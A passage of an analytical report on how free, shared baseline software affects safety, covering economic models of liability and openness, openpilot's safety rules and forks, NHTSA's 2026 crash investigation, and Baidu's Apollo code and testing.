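| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A duty of 0.30 has no effect, because the upstream developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. Just above 0.375, the developer is better off doing nothing, and final safety drops by a quarter. A duty above 0.50 raises safety if both parties stay in the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, for every split of the revenue that gives both parties a share, some weak duty lowers safety.

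Safety requirements on both parties can avoid the problem. If the upstream developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the downstream firm must reach 1, final safety doubles to 1 and each party's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. They couldn't get this result by agreement alone, because the downstream firm moves last and would gain by doing less than it agreed to.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to the stylised quadratic costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. In that model, the downstream firm normally adds a fixed amount to the safety level it receives, so upstream work raises both final safety and revenue. Under a duty, upstream work no longer does this, because the firm's final safety level will be 0.49 whether or not the developer helps. Tsoy's firms already fill any gap up to their own target,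 so a duty below that target changes nothing. Under a stricter duty, upstream work still saves the firms money, and the provider gets part of the saving because it negotiates its fee after doing the work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the parties fix their shares before the work is done, so the developer earns nothing by reducing the firm's costs.

This suggests that a free baseline could make weak regulation backfire again, since its publisher can't charge for those savings either. Suppose a publisher wants products built on its system to have a good safety record, so it raises the baseline to 100 on Tsoy's scale, when the firms would have stopped at 60. If the law then requires the firms to reach 95, the publisher can stop its own safety work and leave it to them. Safety falls from 100 to 95, but the publisher's reputation hardly suffers. Real legal duties may or may not be weak in this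 sense.

### The openness trap

A publisher also chooses how much to disclose, which affects its rivals as well as its customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an established developer, a firm that builds an application on its model, and a rival developer that enters in the second period. Openness makes the established developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the firm uses it more and pays more in fees. But some of the published tools and documentation also make the rival's model cheaper to adapt. The firm's experience with the first model keeps it from switching, because in the basic version of the analysis that experience doesn't help with the rival's model.

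If experience matters little, the developer discloses everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest. If experience matters more, the developer keeps the high fee but withholds information to retain the customer (Defend). If it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee and again discloses more, because heavy early use ties the customer to its model (Dominate).

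The openness trap can arise in this last case. If a regulator requires full openness, the developer can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to offer a low fee. The higher fee may reduce adaptation even though the model is now easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call this a trap when the resulting loss in the first period exceeds the gain in the second from easier use of the rival's model.

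With one of the paper's sets of illustrative parameters and the strength of experience at 0.26, the fee is 0.5 and openness is 1.41 out of a possible 1.5. Requiring the full 1.5 raises the fee to 2.5. The firm's effort on adaptation falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second, and total welfare falls by about 3%. But if the strength of experience is 0.25, the same requirement raises welfare by about 6%. So the trap occurs only in a narrow range, at least with these numbers. It can also disappear if the firm can use some of its experience with the rival's model.

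Xu and colleagues leave the safety benefits of openness out of their calculation. But adapting a model includes evaluating how it behaves, so a firm that spends less on adaptation may also test less.

The trap works only if the developer charges a fee that it can raise. A company that has released weights under a permissive licence can't start charging for those copies, but it can charge more for hosting or keep its next model closed. Xu and colleagues mention that Meta made Llama's weights widely available through 2025 and then introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, but they don't claim that their mechanism explains the change.

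### When a free baseline works like a minimum standard

Economists were studying minimum quality standards long before these models. Suppose one seller offers a product of quality 2, another offers quality 8, and the law sets a minimum of 5. The first seller has to improve to 5. The second already meets the standard, but its competitor is now closer in quality, so it will have to cut its price. It might also raise its quality to 9 to widen the gap, but the gap would still be 4 instead of the original 6, so price competition would be stronger than before.

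*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) analyses this effect for firms that pay a fixed cost to develop quality and then compete on price. A minimum standard limits how much sellers can differ in quality. Even sellers that already met the standard raise their quality, quality-adjusted prices fall, and more people buy. An appropriate standard leaves all consumers better off than they would be in an unregulated market. Ronnen considers the case for standards even stronger for safety products, because they also benefit people other than the buyer.

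The leader does the opposite of the leader in the race model, which cuts its precautions when a rival gets closer. In Ronnen's market, buyers notice quality and pay for it, and several sellers can profit at once.

The benefits depend on how firms compete. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) found that a mild standard always reduces total welfare if firms choose how much to produce instead of setting prices. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) found that a standard raises average quality when there are three such firms. Both results can hold because better products can cost more to develop than they are worth to buyers. But when safety also protects people other than the buyers, average quality may matter more than welfare within the market.

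A free, voluntary baseline can work like a minimum standard if no seller gains by going below it. This is most likely where weak firms were unsafe only because they couldn't afford good safety engineering. It is also more likely if firms can't easily separate the safety features from the ones customers want, and if buyers can tell when the safety features are missing.

A free shared system stops working like a minimum standard if customers dislike a safety feature or can't see what it does. In Ronnen's model, the better seller improves its product because that is how it sets itself apart from its competitor. Firms that share a free system can also set themselves apart by lowering safety. The free system makes it easy to switch off the driver-monitoring alarm, for instance, which a minimum standard would forbid.

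A standard makes the cheapest products more expensive to develop and may drive weak sellers out, whereas a free baseline lowers that cost and brings new sellers in. Some of them could never have built a driving system themselves and may not know which parts of it keep people safe.

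## What happened to openpilot's safety features when others modified it?

Comma.ai tells people who modify openpilot which parts keep drivers safe, and requires them to keep those parts working. One modified version, or fork, has adopted these rules, and another warns users that comma.ai lists it as unsafe. Since September 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating five crashes of cars with comma.ai devices. At least one of those cars was apparently running a fork.

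NHTSA's demands in 2016 led Hotz to cancel comma.ai's first product, the Comma One, and give the software away. Fortune (2016) reported that the company dropped the device one day after the agency's letter. Hotz tweeted that he preferred "building amazing tech" to "dealing with regulators and lawyers", according to Digital Trends' *Retrofit self-driving tech startup bails rather than dealing with feds*. Once the code was public, comma.ai could not control what software people ran in their cars, so it needed another way to protect the safety features.

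### The code between the computer and the car

An openpilot device has cameras and a computer that runs a neural network. The neural network interprets the road ahead, and other software turns its output into commands to steer, accelerate or brake. The commands travel over the car's CAN bus, the network that connects its electronic controllers. A small separate computer called the panda sits between the device and the bus and runs its own code.

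The comma.ai blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* gives three principles: the driver must always be paying attention, the driver must always be able to take back control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react.

The panda enforces the second principle with a variable called "controls_allowed". Turning on cruise control makes the variable true, and the panda lets openpilot's commands through. Cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake makes it false, and the panda blocks the commands, whatever the neural network produces. To enforce the third principle, the panda limits the commands themselves, so openpilot can't turn the wheel as sharply as the car's steering motor would allow.

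At openpilot's steering limit, a car moves one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. A Toyota RAV4 in the middle of an American highway lane has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so a steering error at the limit could put its wheels on the line in less than a second. An alert driver might correct that in time, but a driver looking at a phone probably wouldn't, so the third principle depends heavily on the first.

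The blog post says none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or anything else running on the main device. That fairly describes the second and third principles but not the first, because the driver-monitoring code runs on the main device, outside the panda, and openpilot's list of programs includes one that runs a neural network for monitoring. A developer can therefore weaken the monitoring without modifying the panda.

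The separation is still useful to people who build on openpilot. According to the post, they are welcome to change the driving models, the screen, the tuning, the controls and even the sensors, as long as they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone. If a hobbyist installs a badly trained driving model, the panda will still limit how hard it can steer and disengage it when the driver brakes. The panda's limits resemble the safety floor in the race model, which no team could lower to gain speed, except that anyone can edit the panda's code.

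Comma.ai based some of its requirements on what its competitors did. At the time of the post, official openpilot monitored the driver with both a camera and a sensor for hands on the wheel. A fork could use only one, which the post calls acceptable "as long as Tesla does". An optional setting also let drivers press the accelerator without switching openpilot off, because Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise both allowed it. By this reasoning, stricter monitoring at Tesla would have led to stricter rules for openpilot's forks. Regardless of what Tesla did, the post required forks to keep at least one of the two checks.

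### The rules for forks

Under the current rules on comma.ai's *Safety* page, a fork must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and acceleration. Developers may change the safety code, but then lose the right to use the openpilot trademark. They must also keep the full set of safety tests, add any tests that their changes require, and pass all of them. If they break the rules, comma.ai bans them and their users from its servers.

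The older blog post told developers to leave the panda code alone, but the new rules let them change it if they prove that it still works. That is practical for a requirement such as "the brake pedal must block all commands", which a program can check automatically. It is harder to test whether a fork has weakened driver monitoring. A developer who lets drivers look away for one more second before the alarm sounds might say the change reduces false alarms.

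Comma.ai can't use copyright to stop people from changing openpilot's safety features, because the MIT licence lets them change the code as they like. It can only withhold its name and its services, and a device banned from those services can still steer a car. The services include online access to recorded drives, and a paid subscription that adds a mobile connection, cloud storage and a longer warranty, according to *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in the Chinese car-industry magazine 汽车商业评论.

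The openpilot fork sunnypilot says in its *Prohibited Safety Modifications* that all its official versions follow comma.ai's policy, and that anyone who breaks the policy will be banned from both sunnypilot's and comma.ai's channels. The document forbids reducing the driver-monitoring settings. It also forbids software that keeps controlling the car's speed after the driver presses the brake, or that resumes speed control automatically when the driver releases the pedal.

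However, the two braking rules on sunnypilot's list cover only acceleration and braking. Under the rule in comma.ai's blog post, pressing the brake must block every command, including steering. A fork could follow sunnypilot's list as written and keep steering while the driver brakes. Some drivers might prefer that on a bend, but it departs from the original principle.

The README for Apilot, a Korean fork for Hyundai and Kia cars, says the project changed driver monitoring and modified the panda code. The README, which mentions versions from August 2023, also says comma.ai has put Apilot on its list of bad or unsafe forks, probably because of the driver monitoring changes and "various convenience options". It says comma.ai will ban any device that connects to its servers while running Apilot, and advises anyone with doubts to install the official version or a fork that comma.ai recommends.

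Some of Apilot's convenience options are close to what sunnypilot prohibits. One turns on cruise control when the driver releases the brake, and Apilot's sample settings for a Hyundai Santa Fe enable it. Another engages the system automatically once the driver has fastened the seat belt. A third shortens the distance to the car in front and comes with a warning that this risks a collision. Apilot also has cautious options, such as slowing down for bends and a driving mode that keeps a longer distance, so not every change necessarily made the car more dangerous.

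Apilot fits the racing hypothesis because it gave up approved safety features and offered more convenience. But sunnypilot is available to many of the same drivers and kept all or most of those features. Both forks are free, so their developers may want recognition or a car that suits them rather than sales. Two forks can't show which choice is more common among drivers.

### How many people drive with a fork?

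Nobody has published a count of drivers who use forks. The number of copies on GitHub has grown from the 6,600 that CleanTechnica counted in 2023 to about 9,200, but this is a poor measure of use. 汽车商业评论 reports comma.ai's claim that more than 30,000 cars use its devices and have driven more than 400 million miles. Neither figure separates official openpilot from forks. An owner can install a fork just by typing in a different web address during setup, so two devices that look identical may run quite different software.

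Comma.ai can sometimes tell what a device was running, since it identified third-party software in one of the crashes now under investigation. It might be able to estimate how many connected devices use each fork. But owners can turn off data collection, and devices comma.ai has banned no longer upload anything, so an estimate based on uploads would miss many drivers whose forks break the rules.

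As a safety measure, the ban has the same drawback. It punishes developers who weaken driver monitoring, but it also stops comma.ai from collecting data on how their cars behave.

### Five crashes into slow or stopped vehicles

NHTSA opened its investigation, Preliminary Evaluation PE26007, on 21 September 2026. It covers openpilot and an estimated 30,000 comma three, comma 3X and comma four devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026), on the news site Electrek, reports that the agency knows of five crashes into slow or stopped vehicles in the same lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four of the crashes injured another 11. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) gives 14 injuries because it includes the deaths.

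The agency learned of the crashes from mandatory company reports, a consumer complaint and its own contact with the police. It has confirmed that a comma.ai system was on or engaged during "multiple crashes", which may not mean all five. Electrek's Lambert quotes its early view that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". A system can be on without controlling the car, so investigators still have to establish what openpilot was doing before each impact.

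News reports give details of three crashes.

- In September 2025, a 2020 Honda Accord hit a vehicle ahead of it on a Missouri highway at about 82 mph and caused serious injuries. The driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and then fallen asleep, according to the police report and court documents that Honda cited.
- In February 2026, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. The police car was standing in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another crash. Two passengers in the back of the RAV4 died.
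- In July 2026, a 2021 Toyota Corolla hit a stationary car near Mona, Utah, at about 56 mph.

The details of the Missouri and Utah crashes come from 汽车商业评论, and those of the Louisiana crash from IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The Louisiana police account and NHTSA's record very likely describe the same crash, but this is unconfirmed. The other fatal crash is harder to identify because Lambert found four of the five crash reports in NHTSA's public data, and only the Louisiana crash among them was fatal.

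The RAV4 in Louisiana was running FrogPilot, a third-party fork of openpilot, according to IT之家. In its crash report, Comma.ai said only that the device appeared to be running third-party software. *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026) reports that NHTSA says other crashes may also have involved forks and wants to find out whether they did.

It is unclear whether the fork caused the Louisiana crash, because news reports do not describe which parts of openpilot the FrogPilot version in that car had changed, or whether its driver monitoring still worked as comma.ai intended. If FrogPilot was using comma.ai's driving model and planning code, official openpilot might have hit the police car too. FrogPilot's developers might be at fault if they had changed how the system brakes.

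The number of crashes on forks is weak evidence about their safety unless we know how much people drive with them. If forks are exactly as safe as the official version and account for 20% of all driving with comma.ai devices, the chance that at least one of five crashes involves a fork is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so such a crash would be unsurprising. If forks account for only 5% of driving, the chance is 23%, and such a crash would be mildly suspicious.

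Neither comma.ai nor Hotz, who withdrew from the company's daily work in 2022, had answered TechCrunch's request for comment when IT之家 published its summary on 27 September. NHTSA gathers evidence in a preliminary evaluation and may then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. Its ten newest investigations in late November, the oldest opened on 23 October, did not include an upgrade of the comma.ai case. NHTSA has not found a defect so far.

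### Is doing nothing always safe?

If NHTSA is right about what went wrong, the panda could not have prevented it. The panda blocks dangerous commands, but when a car fails to brake, the problem is a missing command. Openpilot could therefore drive into a stopped car at 80 mph even with every check in the panda working correctly.

This follows from a deliberate choice. Openpilot is a Level 2 system, meaning it controls steering and speed while a human supervises. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* argues that in such a system "doing nothing is always a safe option". Drivers may rely on openpilot not to jerk the wheel, but never to take an action such as braking. This principle makes sense if the driver is attentive and will brake for a stopped car. But if the driver has fallen asleep with cruise control set to 80 mph and openpilot does nothing, the car will continue at that speed.

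Driver monitoring is the only one of comma.ai's protected features that addresses this danger, and it does so indirectly, by waking the driver. If the driver really was asleep, the Missouri crash is therefore the most relevant of the five to whether the safety design works. 汽车商业评论 points out that investigators need to know whether that car's monitoring was on and unmodified, whether it detected that the driver had stopped responding, and what it did next. If official monitoring was running and failed, the problem is in the baseline that everybody copies, but if somebody had weakened it, the crash would be an example of the harm that comma.ai's rules are meant to prevent.

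What openpilot can do about an unresponsive driver also depends on the car. *Supported Cars*, comma.ai's list of 332 compatible models, shows whether openpilot or the car's own system runs each model's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Openpilot could slow the car down if it controls the speed, but if it only steers, it may only be able to sound an alarm or stop steering, and suddenly stopping steering at high speed can also be dangerous. If a car in which openpilot only steers fails to brake, the fault might lie with the manufacturer's system rather than with openpilot.

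Comma.ai's website warns that a stationary vehicle in the same lane may affect the cruise control's performance, and says that openpilot limits its own braking by design, according to IT之家. The limit helps protect against a false alarm making the car brake violently in front of a lorry, but it also lengthens the stopping distance when the danger is real. If openpilot could slow a car by at most 3.5 metres per second every second, it would need about 90 metres to stop from 56 mph, compared with about 40 metres for a car braking hard. The driver or the car's own emergency braking would have to supply the extra braking.

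Comma.ai's rules do little to ensure that forks brake well for stopped cars. The blog post invites developers to change the driving model, controls and sensors, which largely determine whether openpilot notices a stopped car and slows down. A fork that passes every safety test could still be much worse than official openpilot at this, or better, and the tests wouldn't show the difference.

The rules on the *Safety* page don't mention the car's own emergency braking. In one mode, the Apilot fork takes over speed control from the factory system, which turns off automatic emergency braking on cars with their original wiring. Apilot's README discloses this. A driver who uses that mode loses this factory backup even if openpilot's own safety features remain intact.

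汽车商业评论 suggests that driver monitoring may also make some people pay less attention, because they expect the device to alert them. Comma.ai's advertising, which NHTSA quotes, promises "hands free driving for the car you already have" and software that can drive for hours without intervention. Reduced attention could produce a loss like the one in the race model, where a modest safety floor led teams to take more risks. The worry is reasonable, but none of the evidence published on the five crashes shows that monitoring made a driver careless.

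### Similar crashes in Fords and Teslas

Cars with closed driver-assistance software have crashed in much the same way. In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph at night while using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. Neither the drivers nor BlueCruise braked before impact, according to Automotive Dive. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't order recalls. Its *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) lists alcohol, the limits of driver monitoring, flaws in how Ford built BlueCruise, and weak federal oversight as problems in those cases.

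Tesla's Autopilot has a longer record. Fortune (2022) reported that in a fatal 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, neither the driver nor Autopilot braked for a lorry crossing the road. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* says that partial automation has "considerable limitations in detecting hazards". Failing to brake for something in the road is therefore a general weakness of partial automation, and five such crashes are poor evidence that publishing the code made openpilot dangerous.

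The crash counts also don't show that openpilot is as safe as the closed systems, because they support opposite rankings depending on which Tesla investigation is used for comparison. NHTSA has recorded five crashes for about 30,000 comma.ai devices, or one for every 6,000. Its main Autopilot investigation analysed 956 crashes, and Tesla's resulting recall covered more than 2 million cars, according to Quartz. At roughly one crash for every 2,100 cars, openpilot looks almost three times safer. But in another investigation, of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in poor visibility, NHTSA counted nine crashes among about 2.4 million cars, or one for every 268,000, which makes openpilot look 45 times more dangerous.

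The counts measure different things. The Autopilot investigation lasted nearly three years and covered many types of crash. The Full Self-Driving figure includes only crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions, and the comma.ai figure includes only crashes into vehicles in the same lane. Dividing by the number of cars also does not account for how far each car travels with the system on.

Deaths per mile isn't a much better measure. Three deaths in 400 million miles is 0.75 per 100 million, below the US average of about 1.2 for all driving. But people mostly use driver assistance on highways, where there are fewer deaths per mile. The 400 million miles also go back years, whereas the three deaths are only those that NHTSA has linked to comma.ai so far.

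Even large manufacturers don't hear about every crash. Ford learned of one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when NTSB investigators called after a month. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* uses this example to argue for better reporting rules. Comma.ai is a much smaller company and gets no data from some of its devices, so it could easily miss a crash, particularly one involving a banned fork.

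A fair comparison would need the distance driven with each system engaged, on similar roads and in similar cars, and a complete list of crashes. For openpilot, it would also need to separate the official version from each major fork. The best way to judge comma.ai's effect on safety may be to compare the crash rates of cars using openpilot with those of the same models without it, rather than with Tesla's. Someone who installs openpilot in a Corolla, for example, would otherwise have used Toyota's own driver assistance or none.

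In 2020 the American magazine Consumer Reports compared openpilot with closed driver-assistance systems and gave the Comma Two, an earlier device, a high rating, according to 汽车商业评论. A free system that did well in such a test might have pushed carmakers to improve theirs, as the better seller does in Ronnen's market, but there is no documented case of this. The rating is also too old to support firm conclusions about the current device or the forks that run on it.

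Closed systems have one clear advantage once somebody has found a fault, which is that the maker can offer a fix to every compatible car. Fortune reported that Tesla sent out an online update in autumn 2021 to help Autopilot detect the lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. Such a fix may not work, however. After Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars, NHTSA opened a new investigation because cars with the corrected software had also crashed.

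If NHTSA finds that openpilot is bad at detecting stopped cars, comma.ai can correct the official version. A driver using a fork will get the correction only when the fork's developer copies it. Even a developer banned from comma.ai's servers can do this, since the ban doesn't prevent them from downloading the code.

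## Did Apollo make the companies that used it safer?

Crash records can't yet show whether Apollo made the companies that used it safer. Baidu's website gives the number of Apollo's developers and partners, but not how many vehicles run the public code or how often they crash. Comma.ai at least knows roughly how many cars carry its devices. The evidence on Apollo covers what Baidu released, who adopted it and what faults testers found in it.

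### What Baidu gave away and what it sold

Apollo's public code covers every step of driving, from perceiving obstacles and predicting where other road users will go to planning a path and controlling the car. The first version, released in July 2017, worked without changes on only one car, the Lincoln MKZ hybrid, according to Autovista24's *Baidu attracts top partners for its ‘Android for cars’ driverless project* (2017).

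Later versions did more, according to Baidu's *Releases*. Version 2.0 could drive on simple city streets and stop at traffic lights. Baidu described version 3.0, which added a safety module called Guardian, as a product-level system for low speeds in closed venues. After that, Baidu's advice became more cautious. It asked users of versions 3.5 to 5.5 to test with help from its engineers, and it labelled the models in versions 6.0 to 9.0 "for research purposes only" and discouraged commercial use.

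The notes for the two newest versions, in Baidu's *Release 11.0*, contain no such warning. Version 10.0 monitors the sensors, the computers and the communication between modules. Baidu says it starts a fallback, such as gentle or emergency braking, less than a millisecond after detecting a fault. A small company might never have built this itself, so it is a good example of what the safety-floor hypothesis predicts. But developers can customise the fallbacks, and one built-in option only gives a warning.

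Baidu sold other parts or kept them for itself. It developed a commercial version, Apollo Pilot, for several Chinese carmakers, and it runs the Apollo Go robotaxis. The perception tools in version 11.0 are closely integrated with Baidu's cloud platform for training AI models. Simulation ran on a web platform in version 5.0, and version 8.0 added a simulator that runs on the developer's computer. High-definition maps could come from partners such as the Dutch company TomTom, which agreed to provide Baidu with maps of Western Europe and the United States.

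For several years, a company that built a commercial vehicle on the free code was ignoring Baidu's advice. Carmakers that wanted a production system could buy Apollo Pilot, but its safety record would be weak evidence of how safe the free version was.

### Partners are not vehicles

Apollo had more than 50 partners when it launched in July 2017. The carmaker BYD became the 100th in April 2018 (Charice, *Baidu unveils Apollo 2.5, wins 100th partner BYD*). Apollo had 118 partners by July 2018 (Borgmann, 2018, *BMW Group and Baidu Join Forces*) and 178 by March 2020 (CnTechPost). Baidu's website now gives the number as more than 240. So Apollo gained more partners in its first year than in the six years after March 2020.

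Companies could join Apollo without committing to use its code. The early partners included the parts makers Bosch and Continental and the ride-hailing company Grab. Autovista24 noted that several partners also had agreements with Waymo or other driverless-car developers, and so were not relying on Apollo alone. BMW took a seat on Apollo's board in 2018 while developing its own platform for automated driving.

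The number of developers has grown faster, from 36,000 in 2020 to more than 260,000, but many of them may be students. Baidu designed version 8.0's software packages partly for people learning to use Apollo. A 2024 copy of Baidu's English website mentions more than 800 car products from over 70 companies. That figure covers driving and cockpit products, so it may include cars that don't use Apollo for driving.

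None of these figures shows how many vehicles companies have shipped with the public code. The number could be in the hundreds or the tens of thousands.

### What happened to Mobileye's safety formula

One safety component, a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), can be traced from its publication into Apollo. Three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology owned by Intel, published the rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They complained that companies seemed to be racing mainly to put the first self-driving car on the road. They wanted minimum safety requirements that every such car would have to meet and that others could verify.

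The best-known rule sets the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

d = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

The rear car's speed is v and the front car's is w. The rear car takes time t to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at rate a until then. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

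Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2, b is 4 and B is 8, all in metres per second squared. The required distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the vehicle ahead is standing still, the last term disappears and the distance rises to 65.4 metres.

A company can keep the RSS code and still remove much of its protection by changing one setting. If a developer assumes that its car will always brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the required distance to the car in front falls from 40 metres to 22. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it would then hit the stopped car in front at about 44 km/h.

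Companies have a reason to do that, because a car that leaves 40 metres in dense traffic invites other drivers to cut in. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025), a study using recorded driving in Shanghai, calls the original rule "overly conservative" and evaluates a modified version meant to be less conservative but just as safe. RSS also can't guarantee that a car will never crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) explains that there would be no collisions if everyone on the road followed the rules, but that expecting this is unrealistic.

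In July 2018 Baidu announced that it would put RSS into both the open Apollo code and Apollo Pilot, according to Intel's *Baidu to Integrate Mobileye’s Responsibility Sensitive Safety Model Into Apollo Program*. Apollo Pilot already had its own safety model, DPS, and Baidu planned to add the RSS formulas to it. Baidu also planned to adopt Mobileye's 12-camera kit with its vision hardware and software. The free formulas therefore helped Mobileye sell a complementary product, just as the free driving code helped Baidu do the same.

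The open part of the plan went ahead. At the CES trade show in January 2019, Baidu demonstrated what Intel (2019) called the first open-source implementation of RSS. Intel also published a free software library for RSS, *ad-rss-lib*, whose description lists Apollo as a system that uses it.

However, RSS seems to have had a weaker role in Apollo than Mobileye intended. Intel's *RSS System Architecture Overview* places RSS beside the planning software, as a "safety envelope" around the planner's output. This independent check can restrict a dangerous plan even if the planner is faulty, much as the panda restricts openpilot's commands. But according to Intel's *FAQ*, Apollo built RSS into the planning module "to provide additional information". A planner can weigh this information against other goals, or might misuse it because of a bug.

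Intel's library calculates limits on acceleration but leaves enforcing them to whoever installs it, because enforcement depends on the vehicle. It also omits some of the original rules, including those for road users hidden from view.

It is unclear whether RSS is still in Apollo's public code, or whether Apollo Pilot ever shipped with it. Baidu's release notes for versions 3.0 to 11.0 don't list RSS among the main features.

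The idea has spread further as a written rule. China's standards body for intelligent transport approved a proposal to base a safety standard on RSS, and Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Gains Traction Worldwide* describes similar work at the engineering association IEEE. In 2025 the developers of Autoware, another open driving system, added an RSS rule for where to stop behind a vehicle, according to a changelog on ROS Index. Companies unwilling to build on a rival's code can still adopt a formula, though they must choose its settings themselves.

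### Faults in the public code

Anyone can examine Apollo for faults, and researchers have done so for years. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises the best-known early study, which Garcia and colleagues published in 2020. They examined 499 bugs that developers had dealt with in Apollo and Autoware, and identified 13 root causes (such as faulty algorithms, data or memory use), 20 symptoms (such as wrong speed or a wrong path) and 18 affected components. Baidu has since rewritten much of Apollo, so the study describes an older version of it. The study also counts bugs in the code rather than accidents.

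*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that changes to how modules connect and interact made up 12.4% of the fixes it classified in Apollo, compared with 4.6% in Autoware. It links the difference to the range of hardware and software that Apollo has to work with. In the survey, the largest group of openpilot bugs, 31%, concerned the interface with particular car models. A company that adapts a shared system to a new vehicle is therefore working on code where bugs are common, and the upstream developer may never have tested that company's combination of hardware and software.

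*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. Apollo's planner first decides which of 14 situations the car is in, such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. It then works through a sequence of stages, such as stopping, creeping forward and driving on. Kim and colleagues read the code and found 80 possible transitions between situations, including from a situation to itself. They combined many of these with the behaviour of other vehicles and ran 20,635 tests in a simulator. After each round, their program altered the scenarios that had come closest to causing trouble and ran them again.

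The tests produced 520 hazardous behaviours, which Kim and colleagues traced to 15 root causes. They patched four, and those faults disappeared without apparent side effects. The program was searching for failures, so the results don't mean that Apollo fails in 2.5% of situations on the road. Hazardous behaviours also included getting stuck or missing the destination, as well as crashing. But the tests exercised only 63% of the decisions in the planner's code, so there may be more faults.

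This supports one part of the safety-floor hypothesis. Seven outsiders found and fixed faults that every company using the planner would otherwise have had to find for itself, and they needed the source code to do it. Their work made vehicles safer only if Baidu or its partners installed the patches.

Kim and colleagues tested version 7.0, even though Baidu had released version 10.0 in December 2024. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also used 7.0. Even safety researchers stay on old versions, perhaps because their simulators work with them, so these studies can't show whether the same faults persist in version 11.0. A company with a heavily modified copy has a stronger reason to delay updating, since it would have to merge its own changes and test the vehicle again. Version 9.0 might help, because it lets developers add features as plugins without editing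 the core code.

Shared systems also inherit faults from the software they use. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) scanned Apollo, openpilot and Autoware and linked critical and high-severity vulnerabilities mainly to outdated or insecure packages. Its examples are JavaScript packages, which are more likely to belong to a project's web tools than to the software that controls the brakes.

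All of this testing was on public code. To find out how often faults pass to derived systems, researchers would have to run the same scenarios on partners' modified versions, which the Apache licence allows partners to keep private.

### Baidu's robotaxis and their rivals

The free code and Baidu's own fleet now have different purposes. Version 11.0 of the code is for delivery vans, street sweepers, patrol vehicles and shuttles, and its new features include hill starts and driving close to kerbs. Baidu's fleet, Apollo Go, carries passengers through city traffic and has logged more than 23 million rides and 240 million fully driverless kilometres (Lucia, 2026, *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis*).

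The technology seems to be diverging too. The planner that Kim and colleagues tested uses explicit rules. Baidu's chief driving architect, Liang Wang, told Lucia that virtual testing helps catch problems before the company widely deploys end-to-end models, which are neural networks that turn sensor data into driving decisions with few or no handwritten steps. Wang's team considers such models less predictable. *Baidu stellt Weltmodell Apollo World vor* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that 100 robotaxis already use a new architecture.

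The two systems may still share parts. Gabriella reports in *Baidu launches Apollo Open Platform 10.0 to advance autonomous driving development* that Baidu designed version 10.0 around its foundation model for driving. However, the release notes don't list that model among the features developers receive, and Baidu has not published a comparison of the two systems.

Because Baidu runs so many robotaxis, it has a reason to pay for fixes, but only to the software those cars use. If they don't use the public planner, a fault in it would do Baidu little harm beyond some embarrassment.

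A company that downloads Apollo also doesn't get Baidu's testing. Lucia reports that each new version of Baidu's driving model needs more than 700,000 km of road tests on average. *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) reports that Baidu equates 100,000 km with about three years of driving by one test car. At that rate, one car would need about 21 years to test one version, and a start-up with ten cars would need about two. Baidu's new simulator, Apollo World, can generate up to 100,000 km a day, so it could cover the same distance in a week, although simulated driving can't replace all road tests.

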